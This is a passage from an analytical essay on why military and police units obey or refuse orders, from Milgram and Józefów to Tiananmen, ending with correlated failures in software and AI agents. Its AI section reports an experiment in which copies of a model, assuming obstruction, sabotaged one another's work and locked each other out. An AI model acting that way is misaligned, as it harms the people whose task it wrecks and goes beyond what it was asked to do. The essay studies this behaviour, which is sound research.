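In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell from 62.5% to 10% when two peers refused. When two peers pressed for obedience, it rose only to 72.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experimenter gave the same instruction each time, so the drop was due to contagion from the peers, not to the order.

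Suppose a squad of 35 policemen behaved in the same way, and 33 of them made up their minds after watching the first two. With a baseline refusal rate of 37.5%, the first two would both refuse in 14% of squads, and only about three of the other 33 would then shoot. In 39% of squads the first two would both obey, and about 26 of the 35 would end up shooting. Two squads of similar men, given the same order, could therefore behave almost as differently as Kuhls's and Sibille's companies. (The second figure is probably a little high, because Milgram's actors urged the participant on as well as obeying.)

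The dozen men who stepped out at Józefów probably didn't have more effect partly because they were such a small minority. Milgram's two refusers were two-thirds of the group, so a participant who continued was the odd one out, whereas the refusers at Józefów stood out among hundreds of men who had not moved. In Granovetter's threshold model, most of the battalion evidently had thresholds for refusing above one in forty.

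Even so, the little that did happen fits the laboratory result. At first only one man acted on Trapp's permission. The others came forward only after Trapp had protected him from the captain. Most later refusals were private. A man spoke to a sergeant or wandered off among the trucks, and few of his comrades would have known. By excusing reluctant men one at a time, the officers removed those most likely to cause trouble without giving the rest an example to follow. Pétain had broken up the French mutinies of 1917 partly by making soldiers refuse alone, and the officers' more lenient policy may have had much the same effect.

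### How far to trust the laboratory

Haslam and colleagues mention two problems with Milgram's data. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts in the published procedure, so some participants faced more pressure than readers had thought. Many participants also seem to have doubted the set-up was real. According to the British Psychological Society, Hollander and Turowetz listened to interviews with 46 participants who had obeyed to the end. Of these, 72% said they had thought the learner wasn't really being harmed, and just under 60% said they had been following instructions.

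Researchers writing in Scientific American reanalysed Milgram's data and found strong evidence against the idea that people obeyed because they thought the experiment was fake. People who have just given someone what looked like dangerous shocks may well prefer to say they never believed the shocks were real.

Milgram's basic result has held up reasonably well. In Jerry Burger's replication, 70% of participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 83% in Milgram's experiment. Time's *Replicating Milgram* reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Burger stopped everyone at that point, so we don't know how many would have reached 450 volts.

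The effect of refusing peers is less certain. The evidence is a very large effect in a single group of 40 people and one loose replication, by Burger, which used one refuser instead of two and found no clear effect. Miller, another psychologist, objected that Burger's procedure differed too much from Milgram's for anyone to explain the result with confidence.

Laboratory participants were also in a very different position from soldiers. They were strangers who expected to go home within the hour, whereas a policeman who refused at Józefów left more of the killing to men he lived with and had to face that evening. A participant could end the shocks by stopping, but when a policeman stopped, somebody else shot the victim, so refusing may have seemed pointless as well as disloyal.

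The experiments are even less informative about people who want to kill. When Milgram let participants choose the level of shock, only one in 40 went to the maximum. The guards on the Helmbrechts march killed hundreds of women after receiving an order to stop killing. Obedience to authority cannot explain those killings, and Goldhagen's argument is stronger there than at Józefów.

Obedience experiments help explain why so many people will play a supporting part. In one version, 37 of 40 participants carried on to the end when someone else gave the electric shocks. Armed units can divide the work in the same way. At Krucha, Zimber assigned some of his men to round people up, some to guard them and others to shoot them. A soldier who couldn't bring himself to shoot could move to another job without stopping the killing.

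### What happened to the people who refused?

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says there is no reliable evidence that German soldiers or police officials died for refusing to kill civilians, so their obedience seems to need another explanation. Frey and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 documented cases in which soldiers, policemen or SS men refused to shoot Jews or Soviet prisoners of war. In 49 of them, nothing happened to the refuser. Most of the other refusers received a reprimand, a transfer or some other minor penalty, and one went to prison.

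In Battalion 101, the consequences of refusing to shoot were mostly social. A lieutenant who told Trapp that he would take no part in actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to eventually went back to Hamburg and received a promotion. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion, and believed his officers thought him "no man". One officer, out of spite, put a man in a firing squad because the man had not yet shot anyone.

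German military law even gave soldiers some grounds for refusing. Under Article 47 of the military penal code, a subordinate who carried out an order he knew to be criminal was himself liable. The court that tried Nöll and Zimber in the 1950s relied on this article, and eventually sentenced Nöll to three years in prison and Zimber to two. Soldiers had these legal grounds long before any commander offered to excuse them, but few used them.

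First Lieutenant Nikolaus Hornig, who served with a police battalion in Poland, refused in November 1941 to take part in shooting 780 Soviet prisoners and told his men that the order was illegal. An SS and police court acquitted him of disobedience but convicted him of undermining his troops' fighting spirit. He spent the rest of the war in Buchenwald concentration camp, though he kept his rank and pay. This is only one case, but it suggests that the authorities worried more about a refusal spreading than about the refusal itself.

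None of this shows what the men at Józefów or Krucha expected. A soldier who had never seen anyone refuse could easily have believed that he would be killed for refusing, and that belief would have kept him obedient even if it was false.

### Refusals that left no record

Prosecutors investigate crimes, so they learn most about the units that committed them. We know the details of Sibille's refusal mainly because he described it in a 1953 letter to the prosecutor in the trial of Nöll and Zimber. If Nöll had gone on ignoring the order, there might have been no trial to prompt that letter, and we could have known nothing about either man's refusal.

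Some commanders may have evaded an order to kill civilians by losing it, pleading a shortage of men or sending a false report. Many units never received such an order, and we can't tell what they would have done. We therefore can't use the recorded cases to estimate the proportion of units that would obey. They are better evidence about what happened inside the units that did.

The errors run in both directions. Men under investigation had reason to exaggerate their reluctance, and many of Trapp's policemen claimed not to have heard his offer to let them stay out of the massacre at Józefów. Browning knew of no other commander who had made such an offer so openly. Goldhagen said that men in at least nine police battalions had learned that they did not have to kill. If so, Józefów was not the only place where permission to refuse failed to prevent a massacre. But we also know about those nine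 battalions largely through investigations of killings, which would have missed a battalion that was given the same permission and did not kill.

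## Do indoctrination and political officers make enforcers behave alike?

Sibille's company killed nobody in October 1941 because one officer refused on behalf of all his men. Communist parties have tried to prevent such refusals by posting a second leader beside the commander. This political commissar, or political officer, answers to the party.

The Bolsheviks appointed commissars throughout the Red Army in 1918, when it relied on thousands of officers who had served the tsar. A commander's order took effect only if the commissar also signed it. Shared command slowed decisions, and Soviet leaders later abandoned it, restored it during the purges of 1937, dropped it again in 1940 and brought it back after the German invasion in 1941. They ended it in October 1942, and from then on the political officer was the commander's deputy.

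China's People's Liberation Army borrowed the Soviet model and still divides command between commanders and political officers. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army briefing, describes how this works. Every unit from the company upwards has a political officer with the same authority as the commander. The commander handles tactics and operations, while the political officer handles political education, morale and discipline. A party committee votes on all major decisions, with the political officer as its secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. Political officers also manage personnel files, approve promotions and report on the commander's loyalty through their own chain of command.

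Officers in such an army hear the same lessons, know that someone is watching them, and need a political officer's approval to be promoted, so few who openly express doubts are likely to reach high command.

With a second leader, one person's refusal is also less likely to stop a unit. Suppose the commander and the political officer can each lead the unit alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing an order. Both would refuse in one crisis out of 400. But political officers all belong to one organisation, so a split in the party or a corrupt promotion system can affect every unit at once.

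China's leader, Xi Jinping, seems to have lost confidence in that organisation. China Brief's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* argues that two of the most senior generals, including the head of political work, probably lost Xi's trust because of how they managed personnel. In July 2025 the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, issued 22 provisions on how political officers should behave. It hasn't published them, but official commentaries focus on favouritism and trading favours.

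The purge has since gone much further. Only one of the six generals named to the commission in 2022 remains, and he is a political commissar, according to Taylor Fravel in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reports that the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures in October 2026. Political training has continued alongside the purge, including the first ideological course of its kind for officers, which ended in June (Zhang, 2026, *Top PLA graft-buster urges more loyalty, ‘political rectification’*).

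Outsiders cannot easily tell what holds this army together. Saunders (2026) notes in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that many analysts assume a tacit bargain, in which the army stays loyal and the party leaves it some freedom in military matters. If they are right, the party would give every officer the same grievance by breaking the bargain, however much political indoctrination they had received.

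### Why did German soldiers keep fighting?

Political officers can make soldiers recite the same beliefs, but soldiers may fight for other reasons. The classic dispute is over why the German army in the Second World War fought on long after it had any real prospect of winning.

The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had studied German prisoners for Allied intelligence, argued in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948) that a soldier kept fighting as long as his squad or platoon met his basic needs, gave him affection and respect, and had leaders he trusted. Soldiers became much more likely to give up when their group broke apart. Political beliefs mattered much less to most soldiers, and Allied leaflets attacking Nazi ideology had little effect. But Shils and Janowitz acknowledged that a minority of committed Nazis helped hold units together.

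The historian Omer Bartov objected that few such groups survived on the eastern front, where most of the army fought. In *The Eastern Front, 1941–45* (1985) and *Hitler's Army* (1991), he studied divisions that kept fighting even though they lost men so quickly that soldiers rarely had time to form lasting ties. He attributed this to Nazi beliefs, which many soldiers had absorbed since their youth, and to brutal discipline, with the German army executing well over ten thousand of its own men.

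These accounts imply different patterns of failure. If small groups hold an army together, soldiers should give up squad by squad as casualties destroy their groups, and one squad's collapse is little evidence that a squad on a distant front will also collapse. The same bad news can weaken the resolve of soldiers who have never met if a shared belief is what holds their army together.

Germans received such news after the defeat at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43. Kirwin, in a thesis on Nazi propaganda, found that people trusted official claims less as the gap between propaganda and the military situation grew. They turned to rumours, foreign radio and soldiers' accounts from the front. Yet the army fought for two more years, so soldiers probably had reasons to keep fighting besides faith in propaganda.

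*Propaganda and Combat Motivation* (Barber and Miller, 2019) nevertheless provides some statistical support for Bartov. It combines German soldiers' combat records with estimates of their potential exposure to Nazi radio. Soldiers with more potential exposure were more likely to receive medals for bravery, even after the paper controlled for their social background, how urban their home districts were and signs of how much combat they had seen. But medals measure unusual effort, so this result doesn't show that radio kept anyone from deserting.

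Nazi broadcasts did not influence everyone equally either. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of Nazis in Prewar Germany* that the broadcasts worked best where they matched listeners' existing beliefs, which the study measured by a place's history of antisemitism. Sending one message to a varied population may therefore leave its beliefs as varied as before, or more so.

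### Soldiers who feared their own state

Fear of punishment may make soldiers more alike than persuasion does. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) studied how Stalin's prewar terror affected Soviet soldiers in the Second World War. Using the records of about 11.6 million soldiers and the locations of more than two million arrests, they counted the arrests within ten kilometres of each soldier's birthplace.

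Because heavily repressed places might have differed from others in many ways, Rozenas and colleagues compared soldiers born within the same 25-kilometre square. In a second test, they compared places on either side of regional borders, where the secret police had been more zealous in one region than in the other. The table gives the estimated effect of having 32 arrests near a soldier's birthplace instead of none.

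| What happened to the soldier | Average for all soldiers | Change, same-square comparison | Change, border comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Went missing, surrendered, deserted or received a punishment | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
| Won a medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

The middle row is the least certain, but together the results suggest that repression made soldiers more obedient and less willing to do anything beyond their orders.

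Rozenas and colleagues explain this with a model in which repression makes soldiers less willing to fight for the state and more afraid of falling short of their orders. Suppose orders call for an effort of 10, and three soldiers would freely give 2, 6 and 12. Repression lowers what each is willing to give by 1. It also makes soldiers mind falling short of orders three times as much as departing from their own wishes by the same amount. The first two soldiers now compromise by giving 7.75 and 8.75. The third was already doing more than his orders required, so he has no punishment to fear and drops to 11. The gap between the most and least eager soldiers shrinks from 10 to 3.25.

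Army units showed a similar pattern. Rozenas and colleagues combined deaths, disappearances, medals and other outcomes into an index of each unit's resolve. Units with more soldiers from heavily repressed places scored slightly higher on average (0.06 standard deviations), and fewer of them scored at either extreme. Another possible explanation is that officers gave such soldiers more dangerous jobs and fewer medals. The researchers can't rule this out, but they found the same differences among soldiers serving in the same units at the same time.

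Coercion at the front had much the same effect as terror at home. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov 2025) counted the secret police officers attached to 1,048 Soviet divisions. These officers hunted deserters and commanded companies that blocked retreats. The study left out the political officers responsible for ideological training. When the number of secret police officers in a division doubled, about two fewer soldiers went missing each month, but about three more died and a smaller share received medals.

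Lyall and Zhukov also compared two similar divisions that defended Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. The 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. In October, captured soldiers made up 3.7% of the 168th's recorded personnel losses and 20.2% of the 90th's. But deaths made up 33.9% of the losses in the 168th, compared with 18.9% in the 90th.

One officer recalled that checkpoints stopped groups of deserters on the road to Leningrad and sent them back to the front. Besides frightening individual soldiers, this may have kept panic from reaching other units.

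Neither study measures whether units failed at the same time. Half of the Red Army's personnel losses in the first year of the war were soldiers who went missing or were captured, so it could fail on a large scale. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes soldiers from newly annexed territories leaving their posts and going home as the Germans advanced. Some soldiers from older Soviet territories, who had lived under Communist rule for much longer, also deserted.

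### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989, with students occupying Tiananmen Square, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers into Beijing. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles away. He was in hospital with a kidney stone when his superiors summoned him and told him to send 15,000 armed soldiers, as part of an initial force of 50,000.

The army tried Xu in secret. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. A six-hour video of it appeared online in November 2025. Three historians interviewed for The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) considered the video authentic. One of them, Wu Renhua, called it the most important material he had found in more than 30 years of research on the crackdown.

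Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) provides an English transcript. Xu told the court that he had asked what the "other weapons" in his orders were, and learned that they were heavy machine guns. He had then objected that the protests were a mass political movement, which the leadership should deal with mainly by political means, and that if it had to use the army, it should keep the troops in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that the lines are clear in battle, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He added that his superiors could appoint him and also dismiss him.

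The trial also shows how political officers kept Xu's refusal from stopping his army. The regional commissar, Liu Zhenhua, criticised him severely and insisted that he pass on the order. Xu telephoned it to Wang Fuyi, the 38th's commissar. According to Wang, Xu said that he could not command the operation and that the others should decide who would. The army already had its orders when Wang tried to change Xu's mind that night and a deputy commissar went to the hospital to do the same.

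Xu disputed some of the words witnesses attributed to him, and those witnesses had good reason to stress their own loyalty. But he agreed that he had refused to take part, and said he had thought his army should still carry out the order.

The leadership also tried to keep doubts from spreading. Wu suggests it may have summoned generals one at a time so they could not share their concerns. It gave the orders orally, which left no paper trail. Xu told a fellow officer the next day that he would stay with the army if it went into Beijing, but senior leaders had lost patience and cut off his contact with the 38th's officers. At the trial, prosecutors read out foreign news reports of his refusal and leaflets that called him a hero of democracy.

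Martial law began on 20 May, and the first deployment failed within days. Crowds surrounded the columns heading into the city, brought the soldiers food and argued with them. The troops had no orders to shoot their way through, and commanders pulled them back to the outskirts. For more than a week, officers kept them away from Beijing's residents and taught them the official view of the protests. Xu's notes from 18 May, which record the leadership calling the protests "turmoil", show that generals had heard the same view.

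On the night of 3 June the troops advanced again, and this time they fired on protesters and bystanders, killing hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates. The 38th, now under a new commander, became notorious for its violence. It was based near Beijing, so the use of soldiers from remote regions can't explain its conduct.

Even then, the units did not all behave alike. On 4 June a crowd stopped the 28th Group Army in the west of the city. Its commander and its political commissar both hesitated to force their way through, and soldiers abandoned dozens of vehicles.

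It is hard to say how much the political lessons contributed to the massacre. Between the two deployments, the leadership also isolated the troops, replaced Xu and gave permission to use force. Any of these changes could have made soldiers more likely to shoot, and the permission may have mattered most.

### Rarer failures, but larger ones?

If indoctrination makes units more alike, it could make refusals rarer but more likely to happen together. Suppose each crisis puts the same pressure on all 100 battalions of an army, and this pressure varies between crises, following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A battalion refuses when the pressure exceeds its breaking point. The table compares three armies, ignoring contagion between battalions.

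| Army | Average breaking point | Standard deviation of breaking points | A given battalion refuses | At least 10% refuse | At least half refuse | At least 90% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 2 | 1 | 7.9% | 24% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Uniform | 2 | 0.25 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Uniform and more loyal | 3 | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Making the battalions more alike, without raising their average breaking point, cuts each one's chance of refusing by two-thirds but raises the correlation between them from 0.23 to 0.68. Refusals by a few battalions become much rarer, while refusals by nearly all of them become about twenty times as common.

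In the third army, indoctrination also raises the average breaking point. The correlation is still 0.58, much higher than in the varied army, but refusals of every size are rarer. The ruler therefore faces a tradeoff between the frequency and size of failures only if indoctrination narrows the differences between battalions much more than it strengthens their loyalty. The Soviet units that Rozenas and colleagues studied were closer to the second army, with a narrower spread and only a slightly higher average. But that was the effect of repression, not indoctrination, on resolve in battle against a foreign enemy.

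East Germany's forces also somewhat resemble the second army. Nearly all army officers belonged to the ruling party. Individual border guards often fled to the West, but no large formation turned against the government between the uprising of 1953 and the autumn of 1989. Then the forces stopped defending it almost everywhere. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, past thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen who did not attack them. On 9 November an officer at one Berlin crossing opened the border to a crowd without orders, and other crossings soon followed. In December, citizens began to occupy the offices of the Stasi, the secret police, whose roughly 91,000 staff put up almost no resistance.

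However, most of these people never refused an order to shoot, because their leaders hesitated to give one. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not rescue the government, and the party was changing its own leaders. Officers who had learned to follow the party line no longer had a clear one. A less indoctrinated force might have given up just as quickly in the same position.

Soviet forces behaved less uniformly during the coup attempt of August 1991. One tank battalion in Moscow sided with Boris Yeltsin, and members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. Other troops stayed where their commanders had sent them until the defence minister ordered a withdrawal. All these forces had spent decades under party supervision, and Soviet troops had killed civilians in Vilnius seven months earlier. But in August the party could not tell them whom to obey, because the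 plotters were senior party members and were holding its general secretary, Mikhail Gorbachev, captive.

Belief can also keep a soldier fighting after his chain of command is gone. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, fought on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he took reports of Japan's surrender for enemy propaganda. He stopped only when his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of duty. One of his three original companions had walked away in 1949, so even these four men differed in how long they were willing to hold out.

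Japanese soldiers had very rarely surrendered during the war, even when defeat was certain. But after Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender by radio on 15 August 1945, millions laid down their arms within weeks. This shows how far a whole force can depend on one person, though it was not a failure by the emperor's standard, because the soldiers were obeying him. Some officers who wanted to fight on had understood this dependence. The night before the broadcast, they occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording of his speech, but they couldn't find it.

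## How do software-driven forces fail?

A single faulty file might stop an army of machines, much as a single radio broadcast stopped an army of millions in 1945. No large automated force has yet gone through a coup, an uprising or a lost war, so the evidence has to come from analogues: ordinary software, AI models answering test questions, and AI agents working on computers. Nearly all of it concerns systems failing to do what their owners wanted, so it is weak evidence on whether armed machines would obey an order to kill civilians.

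### How automated are armies in late 2026?

Robots carry a growing share of supplies at the front in Ukraine. Ground drones completed 31,398 missions in October, according to defence ministry figures in ABC Color's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026), up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Both counts include supply runs and evacuations. Armed ground robots seem to fight in much smaller numbers. Russian sources reported 28 in one attack, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. People steer most of these machines by remote control, so an operator could still refuse.

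Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reports that weapons that choose their own targets are not yet widely used, although analysts say Russia has used them in Ukraine and the United States has used them in Iran. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) describes an attack two years ago in which ten drones that chose their own targets struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. This was probably the first time such drones killed anyone. Their maker said AI had identified the targets.

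Software can be a common cause of failure even when people still do all the shooting. An analyst quoted in Gulf News saw unacceptable risks in the programs that armies already use widely to help choose targets. The analyst asked whether the people who approve these targets use their own judgement or just accept what the program recommends. If a thousand officers approve whatever one program recommends, they will all repeat its mistakes, much as the Patriot crews of 2003 shared a habit of trusting their system.

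### One flaw in every copy

Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes from the day it is installed, whereas identical engines wear out at different times. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the lowest of these rates, that is about 2,000 errors, shared by every F-35 running the same version.

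Most such errors do nothing until something triggers them. For the F-22s, the trigger was crossing the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Scharre's source is a remark on CNN by a retired Air Force general, Don Sheppard, so the evidence for the details is thin. In Sheppard's account, the pilots lost navigation and communications and followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. In bad weather, they might have lost sight of the tankers.

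A much larger and better documented case involved office computers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and watches for intruders. The company frequently sends the program small files describing new methods of attack to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that made the program read past the end of a list, which crashed the computer. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

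Repairs took far longer than the failure. Many machines crashed whenever they restarted, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July.

The flaw was months old. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the new type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. The file of 19 July was the first to require a specific value there. Anyone reading the company's records before that morning would probably have concluded that machines running its software failed rarely and separately.

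This was almost purely a common-cause failure. One crashed computer did not make the next one crash, and computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were those running macOS or Linux. The crashed machines only stopped working. A ruler with an automated army would also have to worry about machines working for someone else, because whoever controls the update channel can reach every machine that accepts its updates.

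### Do separately written programs fail separately?

A government could try to avoid this by buying software from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for military AI. Engineers had long hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

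Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All 27 first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the hypothesis of independence.

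Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, several compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers. But programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985).

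Their idea is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ (theta) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The probability that two programs both fail on the same random input is then:

Average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if they were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 99% of inputs cause no trouble, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. Independent programs would fail together on one in a million, but these fail together on one in ten thousand, even if they were written separately. The calculation is the same as for the shared-mood army, with a hard input in place of a bad crisis.

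Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later pointed out that this need not happen if the teams work in different enough ways. If one team's methods do badly on inputs that another team's methods handle well, their programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Variety still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. We can calculate from their published counts that a majority vote among three of the programs would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, averaged over every possible trio, compared with 702 for the average single program. This failure rate is 19 times lower than the single program's, but more than 30 times higher than the rate of about one in a million expected if the programs had failed independently.

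### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

AI companies train their models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, so we might expect the models to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. In a set of 349 models, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. In another set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

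When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed.

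These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they fail together. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time both are wrong, yet seldom be wrong on the same question. Matching errors matter most when models check one another, because neither will flag the other's mistake. They matter less when different errors cause the same harm. If every drone overhead mistakes a bus for a military target, the passengers are in equal danger whether all the drones identify it as a tank or half identify it as a missile launcher.

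Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked at joint failure directly, by counting the questions that every model got wrong.

| Test | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, free answers, 67 models | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Programming, 18 models | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Science, multiple choice, 52 models | 130 | 0 |
| Science, free answers to some of the same questions | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

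Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models to predict how often all 67 would fail the same question on the mathematics test. The more detailed of two methods gave 2.3%, or about eight questions, but the actual number was 17. The prediction was accurate for a pool of two models but fell further below the actual rate as the pool grew.

As with the army with total shocks, Chen's explanation is that some questions cause every model to fail, however many models there are. If 5% of questions do this, and each model fails independently on 20% of the rest, two models both fail on 8.8% of all questions. With ten models or a thousand, all of them fail on about 5%.

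Chen's figure for mathematics may be unreliable, however. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6%, although leading models had scored above 95% on the same benchmark since early 2025. Some of the 17 shared failures may therefore come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would mark every model wrong.

The science results depend heavily on the kind of test. On multiple-choice questions, at least one of 52 models always got the right answer, perhaps sometimes by luck. Without the choices, no model got the right answer to about one question in eight. A lucky guess by one model is enough to avoid joint failure by Chen's definition. For many purposes, though, a force fails long before all its units do, since one drone that correctly holds its fire does not save the bus from the others.

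AI models that grade other models' work tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false claim in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The study tested 15 models and inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' activity, that share rose slightly.

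Accuracy matters too, and often more than variety. If two checkers each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts that share from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving *p* and leaving ρ at 0.36 cuts it to 2.0%. An army that replaced half of its targeting models with less accurate ones to add variety could easily end up with more joint errors.

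### Agents that act alike

Test questions are a limited guide because much of what soldiers do has no correct answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with AI agents, models that carry out longer tasks with little supervision. In one, 30 agents running on the same model began building a game at the same time. Each could name its own branch of the code anything, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

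Other groups of agents also tended to act alike. When agents were free to write a story about anything, several chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects failed in similar ways. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

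Behaviour that is harmless in one agent can overwhelm a system when every agent does it. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity. The agents set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Anthropic concludes that agents in the same situation will behave much more alike than people would. That is plausible, but none of these examples includes people doing the same task, and thirty programmers from one company might also have chosen some of the same names.

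Agents that behave alike don't necessarily take the same side. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each copy soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the copies began to sabotage one another's work. Some runs ended when one copy locked the others out. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

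If a state gave conflicting orders to identical machines, they might fight each other. Their commander would then face both a split force and a common failure, because every copy would have escalated for the same reason.

### Same model or mutual influence?

Agents may act alike because they run on the same model (a common cause) or because they read one another's messages (possible contagion). The 18 agents with the same branch name had all started at the same time, so the shared model is the more likely explanation. In a longer task, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

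Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated them by running the same agents in groups and alone. Each run had 25 agents based on one small model, and each agent was given a role, such as nurse or factory worker, and a position on a political question. Twelve agents started on each side and one was neutral. Over ten rounds, agents in groups read some or all of the others' arguments, while agents in the solo runs saw only their own.

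| Condition | Average loss of variance in opinions |
|---|---|
| Alone | 44% |
| Group, each reading about six others | 70% |
| Group in two loosely linked blocks | 82% |
| Group, each reading all the others | 86% |

The agents lost variety even without contact, and all of that loss came in the second round, partly because the researchers stopped telling the agents how strongly to word their views after the first round. Agents in groups kept losing variety for longer. If we subtract the loss without contact from the loss in the fully connected groups, about half of the group loss remains. By this estimate, influence accounts for that half, and the model and its instructions account for the other.

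Influence also changed the direction of the drift. On average, agents became more moderate alone and more extreme in groups. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, although the two sides had started equal. The percentages may not carry over to a military system, because these were small models arguing about politics rather than leading models deciding whether to follow an order.

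*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports convergence in larger models doing more practical tasks. In one test, several agents discussed job applicants over five rounds. The researchers instructed one agent to favour applicants according to ethnic and gender stereotypes, then withdrew the instruction after two rounds. By then the bias had spread to the other agents, and it persisted to the end. Once a failure has spread, removing its original cause may therefore not stop it, just as a mutiny can continue after the company that started it has returned to duty.

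Contact between agents also has benefits. In another of Ganesh and colleagues' tests, one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it. Their discussion reduced security flaws by up to half overall. But some kinds of flaw became more common in the code that the reviewers approved, and different models tended to overlook the same kinds, so the remaining errors were more alike.

More capable models may be better at resisting a mistaken majority. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option and facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

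### Which safeguards reduce joint failure?

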